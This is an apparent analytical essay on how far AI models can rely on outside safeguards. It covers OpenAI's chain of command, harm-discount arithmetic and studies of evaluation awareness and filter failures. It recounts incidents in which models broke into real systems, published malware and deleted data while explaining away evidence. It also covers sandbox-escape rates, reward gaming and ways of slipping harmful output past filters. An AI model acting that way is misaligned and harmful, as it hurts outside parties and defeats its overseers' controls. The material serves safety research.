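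The reply to the objection depends on whether developers can train a model to tell these two questions apart. Rewarding anything that looks like caution probably won't teach this distinction. During the Mythos Preview training run, Anthropic found that the model was adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. A reward for caution could go wrong in the same way, producing a model that adds several warnings to a paracetamol dose but gets the dose wrong.

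## Third position: fixed limits everywhere, and context for the rest

People who hold the third position want a few limits that apply everywhere, and they would have the model use credible evidence about its deployment to decide the rest. No description of a setting should persuade a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. But a nurse and a fourteen-year-old who ask the same question about painkillers may need different answers, so a model that ignores its setting will probably serve one of them badly.

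Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, argued for dividing the work in this way in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, the May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. O'Keefe thought they had made several important points and some mistaken ones. O'Keefe wrote that deciding whether a safety measure belongs in the model, the system or the setting of use takes skill and careful thought, and that blanket statements ruling any of them out don't help.

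The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for sexual images of children. O'Keefe thinks there is no general rule to make exceptions to, and that a developer has to consider each harm separately.

### How much to discount

The third position gives developers who work case by case a rule for deciding. The model should discount its own responsibility less when the harm is more severe and irreversible, and when the evidence of other safeguards is weaker.

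A model discounts a possible harm when it counts only part of it because something else may prevent it. Let *q* be the chance that someone misuses an answer, *H* the harm if they succeed, and *p* the chance that another safeguard stops the misuse. The expected harm is *q* × (1 − *p*) × *H*, and the model should answer if the benefit of answering is greater. If a filter stops nine misuses in ten, the model counts a tenth of the harm it would count without the filter.

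Severity is already in this formula as *H*. One reason for it to also reduce the discount is that the model's estimate of *p* can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people misuse an answer and the model expects a filter to stop 900 of them, but it stops only 500. If the harm is a nuisance email, the developer hears the complaints and corrects the estimate. If it is a poisoning, 400 more people than expected have been hurt before anyone learns that the estimate was wrong.

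The other reason is that the same claim is weaker evidence when it comes with a more dangerous request. Nearly everyone who asks about the dose on a medicine packet is honest, so a few liars barely reduce how much the model can trust what people tell it. Very few honest people need a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily, so liars could be a large share of those who ask and add that a safety officer reviews every answer.

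KIberblick describes an example from OpenAI's October 2026 Spec that fits the rule well. An agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The new details weaken the evidence that the bill is genuine, and the user may not get the money back.

A model could in principle do this calculation for nerve agents too, and would nearly always refuse. Supporters of fixed limits don't want it to try, because if a good enough argument could get the answer, attackers would keep looking for one. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI tells the model not to let a user's message change how it interprets higher-ranking rules, whether the message is a command, a moral plea that thousands will die, or a clever argument. An honest vaccine researcher therefore gets the same refusal as a terrorist, however good the researcher's evidence. This drawback is easier to accept if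 the list of fixed limits is short.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI builds this division into its *chain of command*, the ranking that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. The 2025 Spec has five levels of authority. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which deployers and users cannot override, from defaults, which are the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference.

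| Level | Who can give instructions at this level | Who can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody downstream | No steps for making chemical weapons |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | OpenAI | No erotica or gore outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | Deployers, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; deployers can change the defaults | A maths tutor gives hints, not solutions |
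| User | Users, plus some defaults in the Spec | Deployers and users, if they do so explicitly | No insults, unless the user asks to be roasted |
| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Spec | Anyone, even by implication | No swearing, unless the user wants a realistic pirate |

The model first collects every instruction that might apply. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction or that a later message at the same level has replaced. Text in web pages, attached files and quotations has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. Suppose a deployer has told a maths tutor to give hints rather than solutions. If a pupil tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it keeps giving hints, because the deployer outranks the pupil.

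Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 revision left the ranking fundamentally unchanged and that the Spec is still the only source of root-level rules. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and deployers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

OpenAI's content rules loosen as the stakes fall. Under the 2025 Spec, the model must never produce sexual content involving minors, even by rewriting text that the user supplies. It must not provide a precise recipe for methamphetamine, even for a historical or educational purpose, but it may describe the drug in general terms and translate drug-related text that the user supplies. It may write erotica or gore in suitable contexts, such as science, news or art.

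OpenAI also leaves some of the work to outside safeguards in its translation rule. It lets the model help because a user who already has a text gains little from a translation. OpenAI says that it may block particular requests or watch for unusual activity at the system level, and that the model often won't have enough context to judge. This follows O'Keefe's division of labour, since OpenAI puts each measure where it expects that measure to work.

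### The painkiller question in three settings

The maximum dose of paracetamol is printed on the packet, so a sensible model gives it in almost any setting. Questions about how much is toxic are harder to handle. A nurse may need the figure to treat a patient, and a parent may have lost count of a child's doses, but someone planning an overdose could use it as a target.

In the hospital tool, the model has only the deployer's word that its users are ward staff, but the question fits the setting and a false claim would do limited harm. The model should give the treatment thresholds, explain how they depend on weight and timing, and suggest the poisons service for difficult cases. The pharmacist's review of orders is no reason for the model to be less careful, because the pharmacist never sees the nurse's question.

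If the nurse then asks the model to draft an order, the model can take the pharmacist's review into account. With good evidence that the review happens, it could leave out a long list of rare drug interactions that the pharmacist will check anyway. It should still ask for the patient's weight, which takes seconds. Unlike stand-alone behaviour, the third position lets the model leave a minor error for the pharmacist to catch, provided the review actually happens.

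Even a hospital's prompt doesn't settle every case. If a staff member writes that they can't go on and asks what dose would kill them, the model should withhold the figure and help them find support. OpenAI's 2025 root-level rule against encouraging self-harm applies when the context strongly suggests a risk to someone's life, even if the person hasn't said so.

In the teenagers' app, the moderators may not read the conversation until tomorrow, too late to stop someone from acting on the figure tonight. The model should leave the figure out, ask whether somebody has taken too much, and explain that anyone who has gone over the packet limit needs medical help at once. OpenAI also adds hard rules for users under 18.

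With no system prompt, the model has no evidence of any other protection. For information with both harmful and legitimate uses, OpenAI's 2025 guidance is to give neutral facts without detailed steps or calculations that would add to the danger. The model can explain that an overdose may do damage before the person feels ill and that treatment works best early, so a worried parent still learns to call for help at once. But it shouldn't calculate a toxic dose for a stranger's body weight.

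Suppose someone in each setting asks how to grow a tiny sample of a dangerous pathogen into enough to infect people. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes a similar request, and the approved reply is a flat refusal. The model should still refuse even if the hospital's prompt adds, truthfully, that a biosafety officer reads every answer, an output filter is running and the terminal has no internet connection. The officer can't take the knowledge back from someone who has read it, and nurses don't need to mass-produce a pathogen to treat an infection. The limit is narrow, so the model can still answer related questions. For example, OpenAI approves a plain yes when a user asks whether Ebola is on the US government's list of regulated pathogens.

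### Who draws the line

People who agree that some limits should be fixed may still disagree about which ones. OpenAI's root-level rules cover nerve agents, and in 2025 they also covered song lyrics. In one example, a deployer tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full. The model must still refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book, although a library might well have a licence to share it. Copyright infringement is neither catastrophic nor especially hard to put right, so the rule about severity and evidence can't explain this limit. OpenAI also aims to protect itself from legal and reputational harm, which seems a likelier reason, and a list of fixed limits that starts with catastrophes can grow to cover those risks to the company too.

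OpenAI can also change the limits, which are fixed only for deployers and users. Besides demoting its section on side effects, it changed its explanation of what root-level rules are for. According to Mowshowitz, the new explanation puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on private information and breaches of the law. Mowshowitz thinks the change was bad, though most of the key elements remain.

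Supporters of fixed limits reply that developers should publish them. OpenAI argues that publishing its rules helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake, and forces the company to make its changes explicit. Mowshowitz could criticise the change because OpenAI had published both versions. Constantin reports that OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck.

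Publishing the rules helps most if they settle hard cases. OpenAI's standard is that a reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rules. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show what OpenAI wants when its principles conflict. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing model specs and listed eight open problems.

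### Deployers who misdescribe their setting

Someone who wants to know toxic doses for a bad purpose can write "the users are ward staff" as easily as a hospital can. An honest hospital may also describe a pharmacist's check that its night shift routinely skips.

The model can do a little about this by being careful with its own guesses. KIberblick reports that under the October 2026 Spec, the model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and weigh the value of context against the risk that it is out of date or misunderstood. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. By analogy, a clinical tone should count for less than a hospital's explicit statement that a pharmacist reviews every order.

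Supporters of the third position have a better answer, which is to let deployers prove who they are instead of just saying so. A developer could check a hospital's registration and pass the result to the model through a channel that the hospital can't write to. OpenAI's system level could be that channel, since only OpenAI can give instructions there. OpenAI already uses it to vary rules by product and by user characteristics such as age. Anthropic similarly vets organisations for Mythos 5, although this changes the filters and not what the model is told.

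Verification also fits OpenAI's rule that the model should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking would make honest users justify ordinary questions, and it wouldn't stop dishonest users, who would lie.

Checking a registration can confirm that the deployer is a hospital, but not that a pharmacist will read tonight's orders. A developer can be much surer of a filter it runs itself, and could tell the model when that filter is on. Safeguards that depend on the deployer's staff would need repeated audits, which a small clinic may not be able to afford. Until someone has checked these safeguards, the model following this rule gives them little weight where the harm would be serious.

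### Predictability

A model that responds to context can give three different answers to the same question, and a user who sees only one of them can't tell why. OpenAI offers its explicit rules partly to address this, saying they replace many separate judgement calls with guidance that reduces variation across similar prompts.

OpenAI's models don't always follow that guidance. When the company tested several of them against the whole Spec, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, but the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. These figures cover tone and personality as well as safety, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so they don't show how often a current model breaks a hard rule. Other companies' models have the same problem. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to compare 16 models with the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found significant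 and consistent discrepancies.

Fixed limits are at least easier to test. A tester can put the same pathogen request behind a hundred different system prompts and count any useful answer as a failure. To test the toxic-dose question the same way, the tester would first have to decide the right answer for each prompt.

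## Can a model know which safeguards are present?

A model can take a safeguard into account only if it can tell that the safeguard is there. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its assistant has to rely on what it can observe in the current conversation and rarely knows "what safeguards exist outside the model". A more intelligent model would still have this problem, because a filter that lets an answer pass leaves no trace in the text.

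### What a model has to go on

A model has to work out its surroundings from the text it receives, and somebody else wrote most of that text.

| Cue | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A system prompt | The product, its users and any checks on them | Whoever writes the prompt can invent a check, and an honest deployer can describe one that has lapsed |
| No system prompt | A programmer trying things out, or a downloaded copy of the model | A careless deployer's finished product looks the same, and so does a test of the model's bare answers |
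| Tools | What the model can change | The model sees a tool's description and results, but not everything the tool is connected to |
| A stated purpose | Whether the work is practice or real | A criminal can call an attack an exercise, and a real exercise can spill out of its test environment |
| Results of the model's own actions | Where its commands are going | A good copy of a system looks real, and a model can mistake a real system for a good copy |

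A system prompt and a stated purpose are the easiest to forge because anyone can type them. A tool is harder to fake because the model can try it and check the output. But testers often build convincing fake tools, so a model that has encountered many of them has some reason to doubt a real one.

Tools should make a model more careful, because they give its mistakes real effects. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models that followed the rules completely in text-only conversations could behave in high-risk ways once they had tools. Outside guardrails sometimes prevented the harm while the model kept attempting forbidden actions. The study covered a single domain in a simple simulation, so we can't tell from it how common this is.

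Models also don't always respond to the cues that a person would notice. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examined open-weight models in scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. Whether a model suspected a test depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the setting was. The suspicion disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed the system prompt's instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking. Adding realistic names and logos may therefore reduce suspicion less than making the task more plausible.

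### Four tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had given several Claude models false information about their surroundings. It began its search after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered three incidents. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed.

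All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and none specified which systems it was allowed to attack. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed the set-up mistake that left the connection open. Anthropic's release filters were off, but the models had their normal safety training. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

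Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use worldwide. Fifteen outside systems installed it within an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to get into that company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into an unrelated organisation's systems.

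The models had much the same false information but drew different conclusions from what they found.

| Model | What it concluded about the real systems | What it then did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | They belonged to the exercise; it almost never questioned this | Tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but a fault prevented it; attacked until it ran out of budget |
| Opus 4.7 | They were real, but the exercise included them | Attacked until it lost access |
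| Mythos 5 | They might be real, then almost certainly simulated | Explained later signs away and continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | They were part of a replica of the whole internet; much later, that one company was real | Stopped attacking that company |

Early on, Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet. The library's sign-up process had protection against bots, which the model thought "smells like the REAL internet". In its next turn it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but in the same turn it decided that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, it didn't recognise the genuine security certificates it was seeing, and it took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. A correct date can look false to a model because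 its training data end some time before people use it.

The research model was more thorough. After its target shut down, it wrote about 50,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) while testing whether the internet was real, but it still got the answer wrong.

### Changing the evidence

To find out what had driven these decisions, Anthropic edited the evidence at a chosen point in the record of each incident and reran the model from there. If a model attacks because it sincerely thinks its targets are fake, better evidence that they are real should make it stop.

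Better evidence that its target was real mostly changed what Mythos 5 wrote rather than what it did. Just before the model committed to the malicious package, Anthropic added details that made the target look more real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target looked real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the details. In one run it wrote that the target looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

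An explicit statement worked much better. When Anthropic inserted a line identifying the machine as a live one on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Information about permission changed Opus 4.7's behavior more than further evidence that the company was real. The model took some action against the real company in about 69% of unedited runs. Adding a registration record for an established business barely changed the rate, to 67%, because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading rather than tampering. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

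The research model's decision to stop was lucky. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off if Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and never did if Anthropic inserted one that the internet was a simulation. In another version, Anthropic gave the model an approved way to give up if its environment had failed, and the model then abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

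Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in these experiments. The model started with a long record of its own attack and may have carried on partly because of it. Anthropic tested this by reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

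That last result matters to anyone who wants to tell a model about its safeguards. A sentence at the top of a system prompt may be true and come from a trustworthy source, but after hours of work it is far back in the text.

Some safeguards are visible to the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks the model's proposed actions and gives a reason when it blocks one. Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with this classifier on. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different way of doing the same thing and was blocked again. So even knowing for certain that a safeguard is running doesn't determine how a model will respond to it.

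### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. The company had told the models that there was no internet, and the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that whatever they encountered was part of the simulation. The company also saw a hopeful pattern, because only the newest of the three models stopped on its own.

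By September Anthropic had withdrawn most of this. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. The models did have false information, but the company now thought the models had also read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

A model that errs simply because it has a false belief has made an honest mistake, like a guard who locks the wrong door because he was given the wrong floor plan. In motivated reasoning, by contrast, the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it finish its task. A reckless model concludes that it may be doing harm and continues anyway.

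Anthropic's best evidence of motivated reasoning came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such results as real only about 1% of the time.

Part of this gap is justified. Unlike the copies, the original model had read a prompt that ruled out the internet, and test environments often contain realistic details, so it had good reason to start out sceptical. But enough evidence should overcome even strong scepticism. Suppose the model began 99% sure that everything was simulated, and each new sign was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After four independent signs, the odds would be 256 to 99 in favour of the real internet, a probability of about 72%. In practice,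 the signs are less independent, because one excellent replica could produce all of them. Still, Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never systematically checked whether the internet was real.

The model's answers also depended on things unrelated to the evidence. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked whether the model might be affecting real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it admitted the possibility in up to 88% of answers. Later it admitted this in almost none, though the evidence had only grown. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its plans 7% of the time.

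Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal activity for signs that it privately doubted the simulation. It found some, but considers them inconclusive.

The evidence of recklessness is simpler. Making its surroundings more realistic led Mythos 5 to acknowledge possible harm more often but did not make it less likely to act. Opus 4.7 believed from the start that it was attacking a real company and almost never considered whether it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that nobody had.

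More accurate information about safeguards would correct an honest mistake. It would stop a model that is looking for a reason to continue only if the information were too clear to explain away, and a reckless model may continue anyway.

### Rebuilding the scenario

Anthropic also built new simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. The models started without a record of someone else's attack. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both of which Anthropic trained later.

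This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but perhaps not on Anthropic's earlier models. Opus 4.7 scored 22% and the released Opus 4.6 scored 21%. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking, since an AI system ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour. But Mythos 5 does look like an outlier, and the newer models may have just returned to about the usual level. The improvement was clearer in a separate test of whether models would try to break out of a simulated enclosure. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

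In every run of the first exercise that ended in severe harm, the model had said, correctly this time, that at least part of its situation was fake. The results are hard to interpret because the model might not have attacked a real company, but it might equally have called the real company a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

A model may learn to make this mistake during training. Developers train agents largely on imitation websites and applications, where the agent really is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training tasks, the model used this fact to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. For example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a test environment anyway. Anthropic thinks that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Models could similarly learn to assume that safeguards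 are present if filters always ran during their training, though Anthropic didn't test this.

Training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic had prepared some impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now calls leaving them out a mistake. It later trained another version from the same midpoint with more tasks of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. A model trained on these tasks learns to stop when something legitimate is in its way, and it can do this without knowing whether its surroundings are real.

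### What the model thinks a test is for

Models also have beliefs about why someone has put them in a situation. In a November 2026 study for OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen compared agents' decisions in safety tests with decisions in real use that required a similar judgement. Telling agents what a test was for affected them much more than telling them only that they were being tested.

Suppose an agent correctly believes that it is in a test. While repairing some software, it comes to a file it isn't supposed to change. It may look for a way around the restriction if it thinks the test measures persistence, but it will probably stop and report the problem if it thinks the test measures respect for limits.

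Hsu and Arnesen found a correlation between wrong guesses and larger gaps, but something else about those models could explain both. The experiment in which they supplied the purpose themselves is stronger. It is good evidence that a stated purpose changes behaviour in a test, but it doesn't establish that wrong guesses account for the whole gap between tests and real use.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found something similar in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits.

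Other results suggest that merely mentioning testing can also change a model's behaviour. *WARP* studied web-browsing agents that may encounter an attacker's hidden instructions. On one set of tests, explicitly telling the agents about the evaluation cut the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while a neutral sentence of the same length had no such effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task with an easy way to cheat and, in some runs, added a line describing the environment as part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, compared with 57% and 53% for Fable 5.1.

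The blogger calls these results very tentative. The added line also reveals what the test measures, so it may work as a statement of purpose, which would fit OpenAI's finding. The difference between the two versions is a bigger problem for developers. A sentence that barely affected one model greatly changed its successor's behaviour, so a developer that wants to tell a model about its safeguards would have to recheck the effect with every release.

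Developers can avoid false guesses by making tests look like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, starts from real past conversations with identifying details removed. However, *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* argues that a model with bad aims wouldn't need to recognise tests. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when confident that its actions were real and mattered. Similarly, a model with good aims could be careful by default and relax only when it had very good evidence that safeguards were present.

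### Telling a model about a reviewer

Evidence that a model is in a test isn't evidence that a filter will catch its mistakes. Few studies change only whether the model is told about a filter or reviewer.

The closest study, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), tested four open-weight models in English and five Indian languages. It put a short note before each request and kept the request unchanged. One note said that the company logs responses to improve its service. Another said that the company logs them and that an AI safety team reviews them for compliance with its policies. Compared with no note, the first raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.5 percentage points and the second by 7.1. Mentioning a safety team therefore added about 4.6 points, and refusals went up in all 24 combinations of model and language. An explicit statement that the conversation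 was a scored safety test raised refusals by 13.8 points compared with no note.

The models became more cautious when they were told about a reviewer, which is the opposite of relying on safeguards. The note about the safety team raised refusals of harmless requests by only 1.8 points, so the models weren't simply refusing more of everything. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that mentioning a safeguard will make a model careless.

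But the note described people who check whether responses follow the rules, not people who would stop a harmful answer before the user read it. A model could see the safety team as reviewers to satisfy rather than as protection to rely on, and these two views might affect its behavior in opposite ways. Garg and colleagues also used fairly small models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and switched off extended reasoning where a model had it. Larger models that reason at length have more chance to consider what a reviewer's presence implies.

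*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) contains two prompts that differ only in whether they describe a safeguard. In both, the model helps users plan fitness events. One prompt says that all interactions "are audited for safety before delivery", and the other says that they reach the user unfiltered. To study hidden behaviour, the researchers used such pairs to train a model to behave differently in the two situations. Their work suggests that developers could teach a model to respond to the presence of a filter, perhaps without meaning to, but it doesn't show whether ordinary models already behave this way.

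*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) compared a specially prepared model's behaviour with and without monitoring, and found that further training can increase the difference. The initial difference varied with how the researchers worded the request, and it didn't predict how large the difference would be after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A developer that finds little difference early in training would therefore need to check again at the end.

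A warning about monitoring may also backfire. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested models that delegate work to another model, and warned them that everything their subordinate did would be logged and traced and that they would be held responsible for violations. With a DeepSeek model in charge, the warning cut harmful delegation from 65% of cases to 6%. With a GPT model, harmful delegation was already rare, but the share of tasks that the pair carried out in full rose from 37% to 53%. The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 49 tasks. If that was the number, the rise amounts to about eight tasks and may not mean much. The warning also combined monitoring with blame, and either could have caused the large effect on DeepSeek.

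Other comparisons change even more variables at once. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026), the "watched" prompt includes a threat of permanent deletion and an instruction to be extremely cautious, while the "unwatched" prompt describes the model as unrestricted and highly curious. Any difference in behaviour could come from the threat or the assigned personality. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) changed only the description of who was observing, but it measured the style of the models' language in a debate, which has little to do with safety.

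Researchers could test this directly by giving ordinary models the hospital's system prompt with and without a sentence saying that a pharmacist checks every answer before the nurse sees it. They could then count how often each model asked for the patient's weight before stating a dose of paracetamol under each prompt. The test wouldn't need a real pharmacist, because the sentence would be the models' only evidence of one.

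## What a second layer adds and what it costs

A model that can't tell whether a filter is running has to behave the same way with and without one, so its developer has to choose that behaviour on the basis of averages. The third position's rule for discounting harm used a single number for the chance that another safeguard stops a misuse. That number covers two different failures, because the filter may be absent, or it may be running and miss. Separating them gives this formula:

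harmful answers delivered = *H* × *m* × (1 − *p* × *c*)

Here *H* is the number of harmful requests, not the size of the harm. The model's miss rate, *m*, is the share of those requests that it answers. A filter is present with probability *p* and catches a share *c* of the model's misses. If *p* and *c* are both 90%, the filter stops 81% of those misses.

A developer could reduce the result to zero by blocking everything, so the formula is useful only alongside a count of the legitimate requests each layer blocks.

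### A million invented requests

The figures in this example are invented. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A strict model answers 10% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the legitimate ones. A relaxed model answers 40% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.2% of the legitimate ones. With either model, the filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests the model would have answered, and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones it would have answered.

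| Model | Filter | Harmful answers delivered | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Running | 10 | About 29,770 |
| Relaxed | Running | 40 | About 11,970 |
| Strict | Absent | 100 | 19,980 |
| Relaxed | Absent | 400 | 1,998 |

With the filter running, the strict model answers 100 harmful requests and the filter stops 90 of them. The model also refuses 19,980 of the 999,000 legitimate requests, and the filter blocks about 9,790 more.

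The relaxed model behind a filter lets through fewer harmful answers and wrongly blocks fewer legitimate requests than the strict model alone, which is the best argument in the table for relying on outside safeguards. But a developer that already has the filter needs to compare the two models with it in place. In that case, switching from the strict model to the relaxed one lets through 30 more harmful answers and wrongly blocks about 17,800 fewer legitimate requests. The switch is worthwhile only if one harmful answer is less than about 593 times as bad as one wrongful block. Without the filter, the switch lets through 300 more harmful answers, and the limit falls to about 60 times.

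The filter therefore gives the developer roughly ten times as much leeway to relax the model's refusals. That is enough for a crude joke that breaks a deployer's rules, which is surely not 593 times as bad as a refused joke, but not for a working method for spreading a pathogen, which is far more than 593 times as bad as sending a student to a textbook.

The limit also falls quickly if the filter is sometimes absent. If the filter runs on 90% of requests, the relaxed model delivers 76 harmful answers, 40 of them from the 10% of requests without a filter, and the limit drops to about 313. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, relaxing the model is worthwhile as long as the filter is present at least 45% of the time. At 300 times as bad, the filter has to be present at least 89% of the time. If a harmful answer is more than 593 times as bad, relaxing the model isn't worthwhile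 even if the filter is always present.

Developers can't assume that *p* is 100% even for their own traffic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an 11-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to want a bioweapon, so the number of chats is a poor measure of the danger. But the filter was missing from one whole channel, and a developer deciding how far to rely on it wouldn't see that in an average across all traffic.

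### When both layers miss the same requests

Testing a filter alone measures the share of all harmful requests it catches. The formula requires the share it catches among requests the model has already missed, which may be much lower.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests are in English and 100 are in a language that both layers handle badly. The filter catches 95% of the English requests and 45% of the others, which averages 90%. The strict model misses 45 requests in English and 55 in the other language, still 10% overall. Together, the two layers let through about 32 harmful answers instead of 10. Neither layer's average has changed, but *c* has fallen from 90% to about 68% because most of the model's misses are in the language where the filter is weakest.

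If *c* is only 50% for both models, the strict model delivers 50 harmful answers and the relaxed one 200. Relaxing is then worthwhile only if a harmful answer is less than about 119 times as bad as a wrongful block. The filter still blocks as many legitimate requests as before.

However, shared blind spots don't always favour the strict model. Suppose the relaxed model misses the same 100 requests as the strict one and 300 more. A slightly more cautious model would have caught those 300, so they are probably easier for the filter to catch too. If the filter stops half of the 100 hard requests and 95% of the 300 easier ones, the strict model delivers 50 harmful answers and the relaxed one 65. The limit rises to nearly 1,200. Developers who want to relax a model therefore need to test the filter on the requests the model would stop refusing.

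Some filters can mistake a harmful response for a safe one when it includes the kind of refusal a safe model would give. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences such as "I cannot fulfill your request" into harmful responses without changing the harmful content. They tested nine filter models. One of them, WildGuard, caught 67% of the harmful responses in their original form. For 38% of all the harmful responses, at least one of three refusal sentences, placed at the start, changed its verdict to harmless. Control sentences, such as a remark about the capital of France, did this less than 1% of the time.

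WildGuard's training data explain much of this. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". People who build such data often use a safety-trained model to write the harmless responses and a model without safety training to write the harmful ones, so a filter can learn to recognise the first model's polite phrases instead of the content. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had the same weakness to a lesser degree. Adding a refusal sentence changed its larger version's verdict on 3% to 24% of harmful responses, depending on the test and where the sentence went.

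This could produce a shared failure if a model apologises, declines and then answers anyway, since the apology would help the answer get past the filter. Feng and colleagues inserted the sentences themselves, so their results don't show how often models do this. The weakness also looks fixable. Refusal sentences had little more effect than the control sentences on two filters whose training data included more varied safe responses. In seven other filters, switching off a small set of internal components cut the average failure rate for sentences placed at the start of a response from 16.4% to 3.4% on one test.

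Language is another likely source of shared failures. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested filters and models in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. Nearly half of the filters had an F1 score of 53.1% or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. F1 reflects both missed harm and false alarms, and guessing would score about 50% on a test split evenly between safe and unsafe prompts. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while other filters tended to flag harmless prompts.

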